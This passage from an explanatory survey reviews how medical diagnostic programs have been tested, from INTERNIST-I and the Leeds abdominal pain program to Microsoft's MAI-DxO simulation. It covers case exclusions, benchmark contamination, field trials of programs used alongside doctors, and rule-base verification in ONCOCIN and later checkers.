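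INTERNIST-I's score would have been lower without the exclusions. Miller and colleagues estimated that its knowledge base held 70 to 75 percent of the major diagnoses in internal medicine. If the program found 58 percent of the diagnoses in its knowledge base and none of the others, it would have found only 41 to 44 percent overall. The doctors' scores would probably have stayed about the same, because the excluded diagnoses were no rarer or more complex than the rest. The program's score may have been lower still, since symptoms of a disease missing from the knowledge base could have caused errors in diagnosing the diseases it included.

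The exclusions also removed the most dangerous situation, in which the patient's disease is not in the knowledge base. A doctor using INTERNIST-I on a real patient would not know in advance whether this was the case. Safety depends partly on whether the program would then leave the diagnosis open or confidently name the wrong disease, which the 19 cases don't test.

This reference standard also depended on human judgement. Miller and colleagues had to decide which diagnoses were major, and someone had to translate each case into the program's vocabulary. Project members had read the answers before anyone entered the cases, and a person who knows the answer may choose terms that point to it.

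### What caused the errors

INTERNIST-I erred most often because it attributed a finding to the wrong disease, which happened six times. In one case, it diagnosed hepatic encephalopathy, a disturbance of the brain caused by liver failure, and treated that as the explanation for the patient's low potassium. But low potassium helps bring on encephalopathy, and something else must have caused the low potassium. The disease profile listed causes and effects together without labeling them, so the program stopped searching for an explanation.

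The program also could not represent anatomy or time. In another case, something was pressing on the patient's stomach. INTERNIST-I could not distinguish between pressure from the pancreas and pressure from the liver, and it diagnosed liver cancer instead of pancreatitis. Two more failures occurred because it could not represent how severe a problem was. Other errors came from findings missing from the disease profiles, faulty ratings and the scoring method, which counted related findings twice and so gave an unfair advantage to the most common explanation.

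Miller and colleagues could trace these errors to particular parts of the program because people had written every profile and rule. They concluded that INTERNIST-I was not reliable enough for clinical use, and said that the published conferences should not be used to validate a program for that purpose. They planned a successor, CADUCEUS, that would reason about causes and consider several problems at once. Doctors also used INTERNIST-I's knowledge base as a reference tool through a commercial program, Quick Medical Reference (QMR).

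*Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (1987), an article in the same journal, reported that few such programs, if any, had an active role as consultants to doctors.

### Four commercial programs

By the 1990s, doctors could buy several diagnostic programs. *Performance of four computer based diagnostic systems* (Berner and colleagues, 1994) compared QMR with DXplain, Iliad and Meditel. Ten expert clinicians wrote summaries of 105 difficult cases based on real patients. The researchers entered each case into each program using its developer's vocabulary, and the program produced a ranked list of possible diagnoses. The experts also listed the reasonable diagnoses for each case, so the study could measure more than whether a program found the correct diagnosis.

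The proportion of correct diagnoses ranged from 52 to 71 percent, and no program was best on every measure. On average, only 19 to 37 percent of the diagnoses a program listed were relevant, and the programs suggested fewer than half of the diagnoses on the experts' own lists. But each program also suggested about two diagnoses per case that the experts had not thought of and considered relevant once they saw them.

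Berner and colleagues therefore recommended the programs only for physicians who could pick out the relevant suggestions and ignore the rest, which makes the safety case depend partly on the user's judgment. A specialist can quickly reject a dozen silly suggestions, but a patient or an inexperienced doctor may follow one of them. The study did not test whether real users could tell which suggestions were relevant.

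A follow-up article, *Relationships Among Performance Scores of Four Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* (Berner, Jackson and Algina, 1996), dealt with the gap in INTERNIST-I's test. It examined seven scores for the same 105 cases. One recorded whether the diagnosis was in the program's knowledge base, and another whether it appeared anywhere on the program's list. Separating these scores lets a tester distinguish a program that lacks knowledge from one that has it but fails to use it, without excluding any cases.

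### Microsoft's step-by-step simulation

A published case makes diagnosis easier in one respect, because its author has already gathered the facts. In a worked example by Miller and colleagues at Pittsburgh, INTERNIST-I started with 50 findings that the patient had and 15 that she did not. The program prompted for a few more findings about her skin, blood and kidneys before diagnosing chronic hepatitis, but Miller and colleagues thought it had nearly reached that diagnosis from the initial findings. The doctors who treated her had to work out which findings to look for.

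Most tests of medical language models have had the same weakness. They supply all the facts at once and score multiple-choice answers, as the review *Critique of impure reason* points out. Microsoft's study, the preprint *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), turned 304 of the journal's conferences into a simulation in which a doctor or AI system has to ask for the facts. The participant starts with two or three sentences about the patient and can then ask questions, order specific tests or commit to one final diagnosis.

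A separate language model, the Gatekeeper, holds the full case file and answers each request. It releases a scan only if someone orders it, and refuses vague requests such as "blood work". A third model, the Judge, compares the final diagnosis with the published one on a five-point scale. It counts a score of four or five as correct, meaning that the patient's treatment would be largely unchanged. Physicians checked 112 of these verdicts and disagreed with five, four of them because they thought the Judge had been too strict. The simulation also adds up the price of the tests, plus $300 for each visit to a doctor, so a system that makes up for poor reasoning by ordering every test will have a high total cost.

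Microsoft's own system, MAI-DxO, uses one language model to play five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, and the second chooses the tests that best separate them. A third argues against the leading diagnosis, a fourth looks for cheaper tests, and a fifth checks the others' work. This is close to what INTERNIST-I did with its scores and questions, but INTERNIST-I relied on 500 disease profiles written by people, and MAI-DxO does not.

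One of Nori and colleagues' cases shows why the order of events matters. A man in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's model o3, working alone, suspected that an antibiotic was poisoning him, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and got the diagnosis wrong at a total cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO considered what a patient might swallow in a hospital, asked about hand sanitiser and confirmed the answer with a blood test, at a total cost of $795. In a test that supplied all the findings, both systems would have been told about the sanitiser at the start.

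凤凰网's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese news article about the later *Science* paper, describes another case. A patient had been falling and bruising for months and had bleeding gums and missing teeth. GPT-5 on its own focused on nerve problems and ended with a vague mix of causes. MAI-DxO linked the bleeding gums to an earlier stomach bypass and a diet low in fruit, tested for vitamin C and diagnosed scurvy.

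*Science* published the study on 22 October 2026. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), MAI-DxO was right in 83 percent of the very hard cases, compared with 36 percent for generalist physicians who could use reference materials. It was right in 80 percent of more typical emergency cases, compared with 47 percent for the physicians.

The reference materials probably helped the physicians noticeably. In the 2025 preprint, 21 doctors with a median of 12 years' experience scored 20 percent on the hard cases, but Nori and colleagues had forbidden them to use search engines or other outside sources, partly because the answers were online. Even with reference materials, the physicians were less than half as accurate as MAI-DxO.

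INTERNIST-I faced a tougher comparison than Microsoft's MAI-DxO in one way, because its rivals included the discussants, who were experts and beat it comfortably. MAI-DxO was compared with generalists who would normally refer such patients to a specialist. Nori and colleagues asked whether such a system should be compared with one doctor or a whole hospital team. The published conferences already record what the discussants concluded, so comparing MAI-DxO with them would partly answer that question. The discussants had all the findings in front of them, so MAI-DxO would need the same information for the comparison to be fair.

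### The simulator can give hints

A simulated patient has to answer questions that the published case does not cover. When INTERNIST-I prompted for cholesterol data that the journal had not reported, the user typed "N/A". In early trials of Microsoft's simulation, the Gatekeeper gave a similar reply, and the designers found that this gave away information. A doctor who hears that a result is unavailable can guess that the real doctors never ordered the test, and therefore that the diagnosis did not depend on it.

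The Gatekeeper now generates a plausible result that fits the rest of the case. This removes the hint, but it means that a language model that has been given the diagnosis makes up some of the evidence. Physicians reviewed 508 of its answers, real and invented, and flagged eight as possible problems. After discussion, they decided that none had revealed the diagnosis.

Other simulations still have this problem. *Case Mix and Protocol Constraints in Diagnostic Language Model Conversations* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) examined conversations from another benchmark, MedR-Bench, in which the simulator sometimes reported that no relevant test information was available. The model, the simulator's replies and the limit on the number of turns all affect when the model stops asking questions, and an overall score makes their effects hard to separate. A tester who wants to know whether a model gathers enough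 evidence before acting must therefore test the simulator too.

### Patients who never appear in the journal

Editors choose conferences because they are difficult and instructive. A program could do well on them and still be worse than a family doctor at recognising ordinary illnesses, since it may diagnose rare diseases too readily. But the advantage of recent systems extends beyond hard cases. On Microsoft's emergency cases, which are a better guide to performance on ordinary illnesses, MAI-DxO still led physicians by 33 percentage points, down from 47 on the hard cases, mainly because the physicians did better. Another study in *Science*, which epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) summarises, found that OpenAI's model o1 outperformed physicians on several kinds of task, including real cases from an emergency department.

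The omission of healthy people is more serious. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that none of the 304 patients was healthy or had a harmless condition, so they could not measure how often MAI-DxO would find a disease that was not there. Suppose 1,000 tired people see a doctor and ten of them have a serious disease. A program that detects eight of the ten but wrongly diagnoses a serious disease in 5 percent of the others would raise about 58 alarms, about 50 of them false. A test on published cases would include only patients like the ten, so the program would score 80 percent.

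False alarms lead to worry, unnecessary biopsies and sometimes harmful treatment. Microsoft's cost measure counts visits and tests only up to the diagnosis, so it leaves out the cost of acting on a wrong one. Scoring only the final answer also fails to measure how well a system considers alternatives. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports on research in *JAMA Network Open* that found language models highly accurate on the final diagnosis but weaker at listing possible diagnoses. A doctor who wants a second opinion may need that list more than the final answer, so the 1994 study's count of relevant suggestions remains useful.

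### Whether the model has seen the case

The Pittsburgh team knew which cases it had used to improve INTERNIST-I and could avoid them by choosing cases from 1969. Developers of general-purpose models have much less control, because their training data may include a published case, a summary of it or a student's discussion of it online. A correct answer doesn't show whether the model recalled it or reasoned its way to it. The journal's paywall offers some protection, but Nori and colleagues accepted that some models might have been trained on its cases.

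They therefore kept the 56 most recent cases, from 2024 and 2025, hidden from the developers until they had finished designing the system. Most of these cases were published after the models' training data ended. MAI-DxO did about as well on them as on the 248 older cases, which is good evidence that memory did not explain most of its success, though it may have had a smaller effect. With 56 cases, a score of around 85 percent has a margin of error of about nine points either way, and a few of the cases may still have been in the training data.

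This protection is also temporary. Once developers train a model on data from after mid-2025, that data may include all 56 cases, and testers will need new ones. INTERNIST-I could learn about a case from 1969 only if someone added it to the knowledge base. With a general-purpose model, a published test can stop being fair without anyone deciding to change the test or the model's medical knowledge.

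Testing on new patients avoids this problem and includes the ordinary and healthy people whom the journal leaves out. In 1982, Miller and colleagues called for a trial on new patients that would compare the program with clinicians on accuracy, cost and danger to the patient. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that Microsoft's simulation did not establish any effect on patients. The company plans a study with an American medical centre in which patients will use MAI-DxO directly.

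## The Leeds abdominal pain program in other hospitals

In the early 1970s, the surgeon F. T. de Dombal and colleagues at the University of Leeds built a program to help diagnose acute abdominal pain. It calculated probabilities from the records of past patients and had no if-then rules, so it was not an expert system in the usual sense, but it has one of the longest records of field testing among early diagnostic aids. Its accuracy fell sharply in other hospitals, yet doctors made better diagnoses when they used it.

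Acute abdominal pain is hard to diagnose. A surgeon who operates too readily will remove healthy appendixes, while one who waits too long may let an inflamed appendix burst. About half of hospital patients with acute abdominal pain turn out to have "non-specific" pain, which has no serious cause that doctors can identify and usually goes away. The program considered seven diagnoses, including non-specific pain, appendicitis and inflammation of the gallbladder. A doctor filled in a form with about 36 items on the patient's history and examination, and the program gave a probability for each diagnosis.

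Hasman's *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain* describes how the team chose these items. They checked whether doctors understood each item in the same way, dropped those that doctors interpreted very differently and defined the rest precisely. When they replaced the probabilities from patient records with clinicians' own estimates, the program did significantly worse. INTERNIST-I's ratings depended heavily on this kind of judgement.

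### How a symptom changes the probability

The program used Bayes' theorem to calculate the probability of a disease after a new finding. This requires knowing how common the disease is among the patients, how often people with the disease have the finding, and how often people without the disease have it.

At Leeds, about 28 in every 100 patients with acute abdominal pain had appendicitis. A typical sign of appendicitis is pain that moves to the lower right of the abdomen. In a series of 305 hospital patients in Philadelphia, 69 percent of those with appendicitis had this sign, compared with 16 percent of the others. Applied to 100 Leeds patients, these figures give an average of 19.3 people with both appendicitis and moving pain, and 11.5 with moving pain but no appendicitis. The probability of appendicitis in a patient whose pain has moved is therefore 19.3 out of 30.8, or about 63 percent:

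0.28 × 0.69 / (0.28 × 0.69 + 0.72 × 0.16) ≈ 0.63

The program could then use 63 percent as the starting point for the next finding. Suppose the patient feels pain when the doctor presses on the abdomen and suddenly lets go, which happened in 55 percent of the Philadelphia patients with appendicitis and 22 percent of the others. The probability rises to about 81 percent.

This second step assumes that the two findings are unrelated among patients with the same disease. If they tend to occur together, the program counts some of the evidence twice and becomes too confident. *Systematic reviews of clinical decision tools for acute abdominal pain* (Liu, Wyatt and colleagues, 2006) points out this weakness in simple Bayesian programs. INTERNIST-I's scoring had a similar fault.

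### The 1972 trial

De Dombal's team tested the program on 304 emergency patients at the General Infirmary in Leeds during 1971 and published the results in 1972. They entered the findings that the registrar, a surgeon below consultant rank, had recorded on first seeing the patient. They did not show the program's answer to the doctors, so it could not affect treatment. They then compared the answer with the final diagnosis, which surgeons usually made at an operation.

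The program gave the highest probability to the correct diagnosis in 279 cases, or 91.8 percent. The most senior doctor to see each patient was right in 242 cases, or 79.6 percent. The program recognised 84 of the 85 cases of appendicitis, compared with 75 for the senior doctors. It mistook non-specific pain for appendicitis in six patients, while the senior doctors did so in 27.

The comparison was in some ways unfair to the program. Senior doctors often saw the patient hours later, when the signs were clearer. The team also counted ten patients as failures because the program could not diagnose them. Eight had conditions not on its list, and the doctors could not agree on the findings for the other two. The INTERNIST-I team had excluded cases with diseases missing from that program's knowledge base. If the Leeds team had left out all ten patients, its program's score would have been 94.9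 percent.

But the program's developers ran this test themselves, in the hospital where they had developed it. They also compared the program with doctors who could not see its answers, so the test did not measure how well a doctor would do with the program's help.

### The same program elsewhere

Liu and colleagues collected later tests of the Leeds program. The table below shows how well the program separated appendicitis from other causes of pain. The years are publication years.

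| Place and year | Appendicitis cases recognised | Other patients correctly judged not to have appendicitis | Testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds, 1972 | 84 of 85 (99%) | 208 of 217 (96%) | Developers |
| Canada, 1976 | 31 of 34 (91%) | 69 of 70 (99%) | Developers |
| Norway, 1980 | 83 of 102 (81%) | 164 of 211 (78%) | Developers |
| Norway, 1987 | 13 of 18 (72%) | 31 of 59 (53%) | Others |
| London, 1992 | 82 of 130 (63%) | 1,757 of 1,855 (95%) | Others |
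| Germany, 1993 | 111 of 211 (53%) | 938 of 1,043 (90%) | Others |

The program missed one appendicitis case in 85 at Leeds, but nearly half in the German test. In London, it identified 63 percent of appendicitis cases, while doctors working without it identified 79 percent.

One possible reason is that hospitals see different patients. Hasman notes that a hospital's mix of diseases depends on which patients other doctors send there. In the London test, only 6.5 percent of patients had appendicitis. With that starting probability, pain that had moved would raise the probability of appendicitis to about 23 percent, not 63. A program that kept the Leeds starting probability would diagnose appendicitis too often. But in the London and German tests, the program missed many cases and raised fairly few false alarms, so this cannot be the main explanation for those results.

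Differences in how doctors recorded findings probably mattered too. Hasman reports that doctors in different places interpreted the terms on the form differently, and warns that this could make the program dangerous. If one hospital's doctors record "tenderness" only when it is severe, the Leeds figures for tenderness no longer apply to their patients, and the program will calculate correctly from misleading data. Hospitals had to train their doctors in the form's terms before the program could perform at its best.

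Liu and colleagues looked for the same pattern in 30 tests of decision tools for abdominal pain, including the Leeds program. They measured accuracy with the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result in people with the disease divided by the odds in people without it. This ratio was about eight times as high in tests at the centre where a tool was developed as in tests at independent centres. It was about three times as high when developers tested their own tool as when others did. Developers ran many of the earliest tests in their own hospitals, so these two effects are hard to separate from each other or from changes over time.

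A large Scottish test was even less encouraging. *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?* (Sutton, 1989) compared two programs of this Bayesian type with clinicians on 6,962 cases at three hospitals. One program was right in 48 to 59 percent of cases, depending on the hospital, and an amended version was right in 56 to 62 percent. The clinicians were right in 65 percent. Sutton concluded that such programs had "no useful role" in diagnosing acute abdominal pain.

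### Eight hospitals and 16,737 patients

*Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) describes the largest trial of the Leeds program, in which doctors could use it. The trial collected data from more than 250 doctors and 16,737 patients at eight British hospitals, and compared 4,075 patients from before the computers arrived with 12,662 from afterwards. By then the program drew on the records of 6,000 patients from 13 countries. De Dombal was one of the investigators.

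| Outcome | Before | With the program available |
|---|---|---|
| First doctor's diagnosis was correct | 45.6% | 65.3% |
| Surgical team's diagnosis was correct after investigation | 57.9% | 74.2% |
| Operations per year that found nothing needing emergency surgery | 313 | 174 |
| Appendix had already perforated, among patients with appendicitis | 23.7% | 11.5% |
| Decision delayed necessary surgery by 24 hours or otherwise put life at risk | 0.9% | 0.2% |
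| Patient died | 1.20% | 0.92% |

The fall in deaths could easily be due to chance (p = 0.34), but the other changes were too large to be likely by chance. Unnecessary operations and perforated appendixes both became less common. A hospital can reduce either one by operating more or less readily, but the other then tends to rise, so a fall in both suggests that the doctors had become better at telling which patients needed surgery.

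The program itself was much less accurate than it had been in 1972. Doctors or research assistants ran it on 5,739 patients whose final diagnosis was known, and its first choice was right for 68.2 percent of them. The doctors still improved by about 20 percentage points with its help. This was possible because they could reject bad advice and because the program came with other changes to how they worked.

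### How much of the improvement came from the program

The hospitals had introduced the structured form along with the computer. The form reminded doctors to ask about every important symptom, and many doctors also received regular feedback on how often their diagnoses were right. Either the form or the feedback could have improved their performance without any calculation of probabilities.

Adams and colleagues tried to separate these effects at four of the hospitals. They divided 112 doctors into four groups, which used the form alone, the form with feedback, the form with the computer, or all three. The first doctor's accuracy rose from 45.7 percent before the trial to 56.7 percent with the form alone, and to 64.8 percent with the form and computer. The form accounted for about 11 of the 19 percentage points gained, and the computer for about eight. With the form, computer and feedback,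 every hospital averaged at least 68 percent.

These figures are only a rough guide to how much of the improvement came from the program. Adams and colleagues do not report assigning the doctors to groups at random, and doctors in the same hospital could learn from each other. They also counted it as an error when the first doctor wrote down no diagnosis, which happened with 14 percent of patients before the trial and much less often afterwards. They acknowledge that this drop explains part of the improvement. Some of the gain in accuracy may simply have come from doctors committing themselves to an answer, but not all of it, because firm wrong diagnoses also became less common.

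In *Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, a review of the field, Sutton (1989) accepted that patients had done better after hospitals introduced the system, but attributed most of the improvement to the form and some to the feedback. Sutton accused earlier studies of poor design, bias and selective reporting, and wanted future work to focus on forms and feedback instead of the computer.

The 1986 trial provides some evidence against Sutton's view. Adams and colleagues' statistical analysis found that the form and the computer each contributed significantly, and by about the same amount. They also considered whether doctors improved only because they were being watched, and argued that the staggered design at four of the hospitals corrected for this. But they accepted that it would be "facile" to credit the computer with the whole improvement, since the package had encouraged inexperienced doctors to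 work more carefully. Hasman, writing a decade after Sutton, still counted the trial as a success and reported similar results from other British hospitals and from many hospitals in a 19-country European project. Those results support the package, but they do not show how much of the improvement came from the program.

Liu and colleagues found only one randomised trial, with 5,193 patients, that measured how such a tool affected patients' care. Doctors without aid admitted 42.8 percent of their patients to hospital. Three other groups of doctors, who had the form alone, the form and the program, or both with monthly feedback, admitted between 34.2 and 38.5 percent. The trial found no clear difference between the groups in perforated appendixes or unnecessary operations.

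Even this trial may not have been fully randomised. Its figures closely match Adams and colleagues' data from Whipps Cross Hospital in London, which contributed 5,194 patients and had an admission rate of 42.8 percent before the computers arrived. If these are the same patients, the unaided group came from an earlier period, so the fall in admissions would be another before-and-after result, and only the comparison between the three aided groups could have been randomised.

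The package probably helped, and the form was probably responsible for at least half of the improvement in diagnosis. Liu and colleagues estimated that a paper checklist would be 100 to 900 times as cost-effective as the computer program, although this depends heavily on their assumptions. The program took about five minutes per patient, according to Hasman. Few hospitals used it regularly, despite its good trial results.

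### General-purpose models and their users

Microsoft's test of MAI-DxO, like the 1972 trial, measured the system alone. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, an Oxford-led team (Bean et al., 2025) tested models both alone and with users, and found a large gap between the two results. The team gave 1,298 members of the public written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what to do about it, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned each person to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or any other source they liked.

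When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases on average. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 percent, no better than the control group. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3 percent of cases, and people using them did so in fewer than 44.2 percent.

Participants often left out important symptoms, which reduced accuracy because the model worked from an incomplete description. Even so, the models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds of conversations, about twice as often as participants put one in their final answers. Accuracy was also lost here, as participants had trouble telling which suggestions to believe. Berner and colleagues had relied on physicians to make that judgement with the diagnostic programs of the 1990s.

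Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with language models playing patients. These simulated users did better than the real ones, and their results did not predict where real people would fail. A developer therefore cannot rely on simulated conversations to find these problems. The three models in the study date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing symptoms. Finding out would take another test with people, because a model that already scored 95 percent alone had little room to improve on that measure.

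Trained doctors can misuse a good system in other ways. Hasman describes a study of hospital residents who were more than 90 percent confident in their diagnoses, although fewer than 60 percent were correct. A doctor this confident is unlikely to consult a program. Advice can also make doctors' decisions worse. Liu and colleagues review a before-and-after study of another appendicitis tool. Doctors correctly ruled out appendicitis in 86.4 percent of patients without the disease before they had the tool, and in 78.1 percent with it.

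AI Consult, a system used at the Penda Health clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, avoids the first problem by checking the clinician's work without waiting for a request. It uses a language model to read the patient's record during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal depending on how serious a possible mistake looks. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compared clinicians with and without the system over 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Independent physicians who reviewed a sample of the records found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it.

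This is better evidence about AI Consult's usefulness than a test of the language model alone, because it covers the errors that remained after clinicians had seen the warnings and decided what to do. But the reviewers relied mostly on written records, and a clinician who documents a visit more fully can appear to make fewer mistakes. Korom and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in how patients said they felt afterwards. Penda planned a randomised trial with the health organisation PATH to measure the effect on patients.

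Penda and OpenAI, which supplied the language model, carried out the 2025 study. The Leeds program's history is a reason to test the system independently at other clinics. As in the 1986 trial, clinicians received other help along with the system. Penda's managers coached them and encouraged them to act on the warnings. The comparison group had neither the system nor this coaching, so it is unclear from the study how much the language model added. A trial could measure this by giving one group the coaching and a fixed checklist, and another group the same help plus the model.

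Testing a system alone is still useful, because it is much cheaper than a trial and can identify a system whose advice is too poor to try on patients. But it cannot predict how the system's users will perform, so a hospital that wants to know whether a system makes its patients safer has to test it with the people who will use it. At the eight British hospitals, a program that was right about two-thirds of the time was part of a package that helped doctors, while in the Oxford-led study, models that were right about 95 percent of the time did not help the public.

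## ONCOCIN and checking rules without running them

Testing MYCIN, INTERNIST-I and the Leeds program required patients, or at least their records, and people to judge the answers. Searching a knowledge base for anomalies needs no cases. A Stanford team wrote a program to do this in the early 1980s while building ONCOCIN, an expert system that advised physicians on chemotherapy. According to *Validation of knowledge-based systems*, people in the field generally believe this program was the first tool of its kind.

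### Chemotherapy by protocol

ONCOCIN came from the group that had built MYCIN. *An Expert System for Oncology Protocol Management*, by Shortliffe, Scott and colleagues, explains why cancer doctors needed help. Nobody knew the best treatment for most cancers, so clinics treated many patients as part of formal experiments. Each experiment had a protocol, a document that set out the drugs, doses, tests and visits, often in 40 to 60 pages. A major cancer centre might use 30 to 60 protocols, some with as many as eight to ten drugs. Busy physicians often relied on memory, so some patients received too much of a toxic drug or too little treatment, and the experiments lost data.

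After examining a patient, the physician typed the findings into a terminal. ONCOCIN combined them with its records of earlier visits, then recommended doses and tests, which the physician could accept or change. The first version covered Hodgkin's disease and the other lymphomas. The team also encoded Stanford's most complex protocol, for a type of lung cancer, in only a month.

That was quick because the protocols already contained much of the knowledge, whereas MYCIN's builders had to get theirs from specialists. But the protocols had gaps. One lymphoma instruction was to "consider substituting" another drug if the patient reacted badly to the first, without guidance on how to decide. The team needed oncologists to write rules for such situations.

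ONCOCIN's rules were simpler than MYCIN's in ways that made them easier to check. Each rule set one value, such as a dose, and applied in a stated context, such as one drug in one drug combination. The rules had no numerical weights, because ONCOCIN treated every value as certain. Once a rule had set a value, the program tried no other rules for that value.

### Seven rules and eight situations

Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe's *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System* demonstrates the checker on the dose of cytoxan in a drug combination called CVP. In the example, someone has added one rule and deleted another, and wants to know whether the changes caused errors.

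The checker first collects the seven rules that set this dose in this context, then lists the three conditions they use: whether the patient's blood counts are good enough to avoid a dose reduction, whether this is the first cycle (round) of chemotherapy, and whether this is the first cycle since significant radiation treatment. Each condition has two possible values, so there are eight combinations. The checker then finds the rules that apply to each combination. Doses are in milligrams per square metre of the patient's body surface.

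| Row | Blood counts good enough? | First cycle? | First since radiation? | Rules that apply | Dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 80, default 76 | Rule 80: 250 |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes | 667, 67 | Both: 250, reduced for low counts |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | No | Default 76 | Previous dose plus 50 |
| 4 | No | Yes | No | None | None |
| 5 | Yes | No | Yes | 82, default 76 | Rule 82: 250 or the previous dose, whichever is lower |
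| 6 | No | No | Yes | 600, 69 | Rule 600: same as rule 82. Rule 69: the same, but reduced for low counts |
| 7 | Yes | No | No | Default 76 | Previous dose plus 50 |
| 8 | No | No | No | None | None |

Rules 667 and 67 in row 2 are redundant because they give the same dose in the same situation. This does no harm at first, since ONCOCIN stops after one rule succeeds, but it can cause errors later if someone corrects one rule and forgets the other. In a program with weighted rules, such as MYCIN, a duplicate can do harm immediately because the program can count the same evidence twice.

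Rules 600 and 69 in row 6 conflict. If a patient's previous dose was 200 and the blood counts call for half the usual amount, rule 600 gives 200 and rule 69 gives 100, so the dose depends on which rule the program tries first. Rule 600 is probably the faulty one, because it gives a patient with low blood counts the same dose that rule 82 gives a patient with good counts. The checker cannot determine which rule is wrong, so it reports the conflict for an expert to resolve.

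Rows 4 and 8 have no rule, so a patient in either situation would get no recommended dose. For row 4, the checker can print a draft rule in English, with the three conditions filled in and the dose left blank for the expert. Shortliffe and colleagues give another ONCOCIN rule, number 78, that sets a default dose for any drug when blood counts are low. It would fill both gaps and is missing from the seven rules in the example, so it may be the deleted rule.

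### Why the default rule does not conflict

Rule 76 also applies in rows 1 and 5, where it gives a different dose from rules 80 and 82. The checker does not count this as a conflict, because rule 76 is a default. ONCOCIN first tries rules that set a value by definition, then normal rules, and uses defaults only if all of those fail. In row 1, rule 80 always succeeds first, so the program never reaches rule 76. In rows 3 and 7 no normal rule applies, so rule 76 sets the dose.

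Rules 600 and 69 are both normal rules, so this order does not settle which should take precedence. The checker can tell the two situations apart only because ONCOCIN's builders labelled each rule as a definition, a normal rule or a default. If they had relied on an unwritten habit, such as putting the most important rules first, the checker would have reported false conflicts.

### What the Stanford team found

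Suwa and colleagues ran the checker regularly while building ONCOCIN. It found missing rules that the oncology expert had overlooked. It also found conflicting and redundant rules, usually because someone had given a rule the wrong context, which put it in the wrong table. Suwa and colleagues do not report how many mistakes of each kind they found.

The checker also raised a useful false alarm when it proposed a rule for a combination of conditions that made no sense. When the team discussed why, they realised that several yes-or-no questions would work better as one question with several possible answers. The oncologists and programmers also found the tables much easier to read than a list of rules, which made the specialists' own proofreading easier.

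The team could do all this before ONCOCIN could run. A new expert system may not be ready for even a simple test case until most of its rules are in place, and by then a mistake is harder to trace. Suwa and colleagues still considered test cases essential, but warned that even hundreds of test runs rarely guarantee that a knowledge base is free of mistakes. A table of eight rows covers every combination of its conditions, including those that no patient in the test set has.

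### Four types of anomaly

Later researchers built more powerful checkers, but the tools were hard to compare because the researchers used the same words for different things. In *Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems*, Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh (1992) used formal logic to define four types of anomaly. The examples below are adapted from theirs.

| Anomaly | Definition | Example |
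|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | Removing a rule would never change the program's final conclusions | If someone is a professor, they are on the faculty. If someone is a professor and has tenure, they are on the faculty. |
| Ambivalence (conflict) | Some possible input leads to conclusions that cannot all be true | If someone takes a graduate course, they are a graduate student. If someone takes an undergraduate course, they are an undergraduate. |
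| Circularity | A chain of rules leads back to its own starting point | If someone has a degree, they are a graduate. If someone is a graduate, they have a degree. |
| Deficiency | Some possible input leads to no final conclusion | If the size is small, the cost is low. If the size is large, the cost is high. (Medium is also a possible size.) |

The rules in the conflict example contradict each other only if nobody can be both a graduate student and an undergraduate. A checker cannot get this fact from the rules, so a specialist has to supply it as a forbidden combination. If the university lets graduate students take undergraduate courses, the checker will find a student for whom both rules apply, and the builders will have to change a rule.

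Specifying forbidden combinations also helps when checking for missing rules. Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe point out in *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, a 1984 version of their paper, that there are no pregnant men or alcoholic infants. A checker without this information will report that rules for these cases are missing. Too many such reports could make the real gaps hard to find.

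### The cost of checking

The fastest checks look at each rule once. They find conditions that no input or other rule can satisfy, and conclusions that nothing uses. For example, if someone types "PROFESOR" in a rule's conclusion, no other rule will use that conclusion, and the check will expose the typo. The work grows in proportion to the number of rules, so 500 rules need about 500 steps.

Finding two rules that conflict with or duplicate each other means comparing every rule with every other. For *n* rules this takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons, or 124,750 for 500 rules. Doubling the number of rules roughly quadruples the work, but a computer can still do it quickly.

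The checks that take the most computation follow chains of rules. Suppose a system has three rules: professors have doctorates, people with doctorates are graduates, and professors are graduates. The last rule is redundant because it follows from the other two together, so a checker that only compares rules in pairs will miss it. If each conclusion in a chain can come from *s* different rules and the chain is *c* rules long, the number of routes to the final conclusion grows roughly as *s* to the power *c*. With five rules for each conclusion, a chain of three has 125 routes and a chain of ten has nearly ten million. The checker then has to compare these routes with one another.

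Looking for missing rules can take even more work. ONCOCIN's checker needed eight rows for three yes-or-no conditions, but would need 1,024 for ten and more than a million for twenty. The method was practical because ONCOCIN's contexts divided the rules into small groups. But Preece and colleagues had two knowledge bases, of about 150 and 500 rules, in which over 90 percent of the rules would have fallen into one group.

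### From pairs of rules to chains

The aerospace company Lockheed built a checker called CHECK in the mid-1980s. *Checking an Expert Systems Knowledge Base for Consistency and Completeness* describes how CHECK extended the Stanford method to detect circular rules and dead ends. It still looked for conflicts only between pairs of rules, so it missed conflicts that arose through chains of rules.

KB-Reducer, which Allen Ginsberg wrote at AT&T Bell Laboratories in 1987, could find these. It worked out every minimal set of inputs that led to each conclusion. In one of Preece and colleagues' examples, a member of the university who enrols is a student, a member who teaches is staff, and a specialist has declared that nobody can be both. KB-Reducer combines the two sets of inputs, finds that nothing rules out a member both enrolling and teaching, and reports a possible contradiction.

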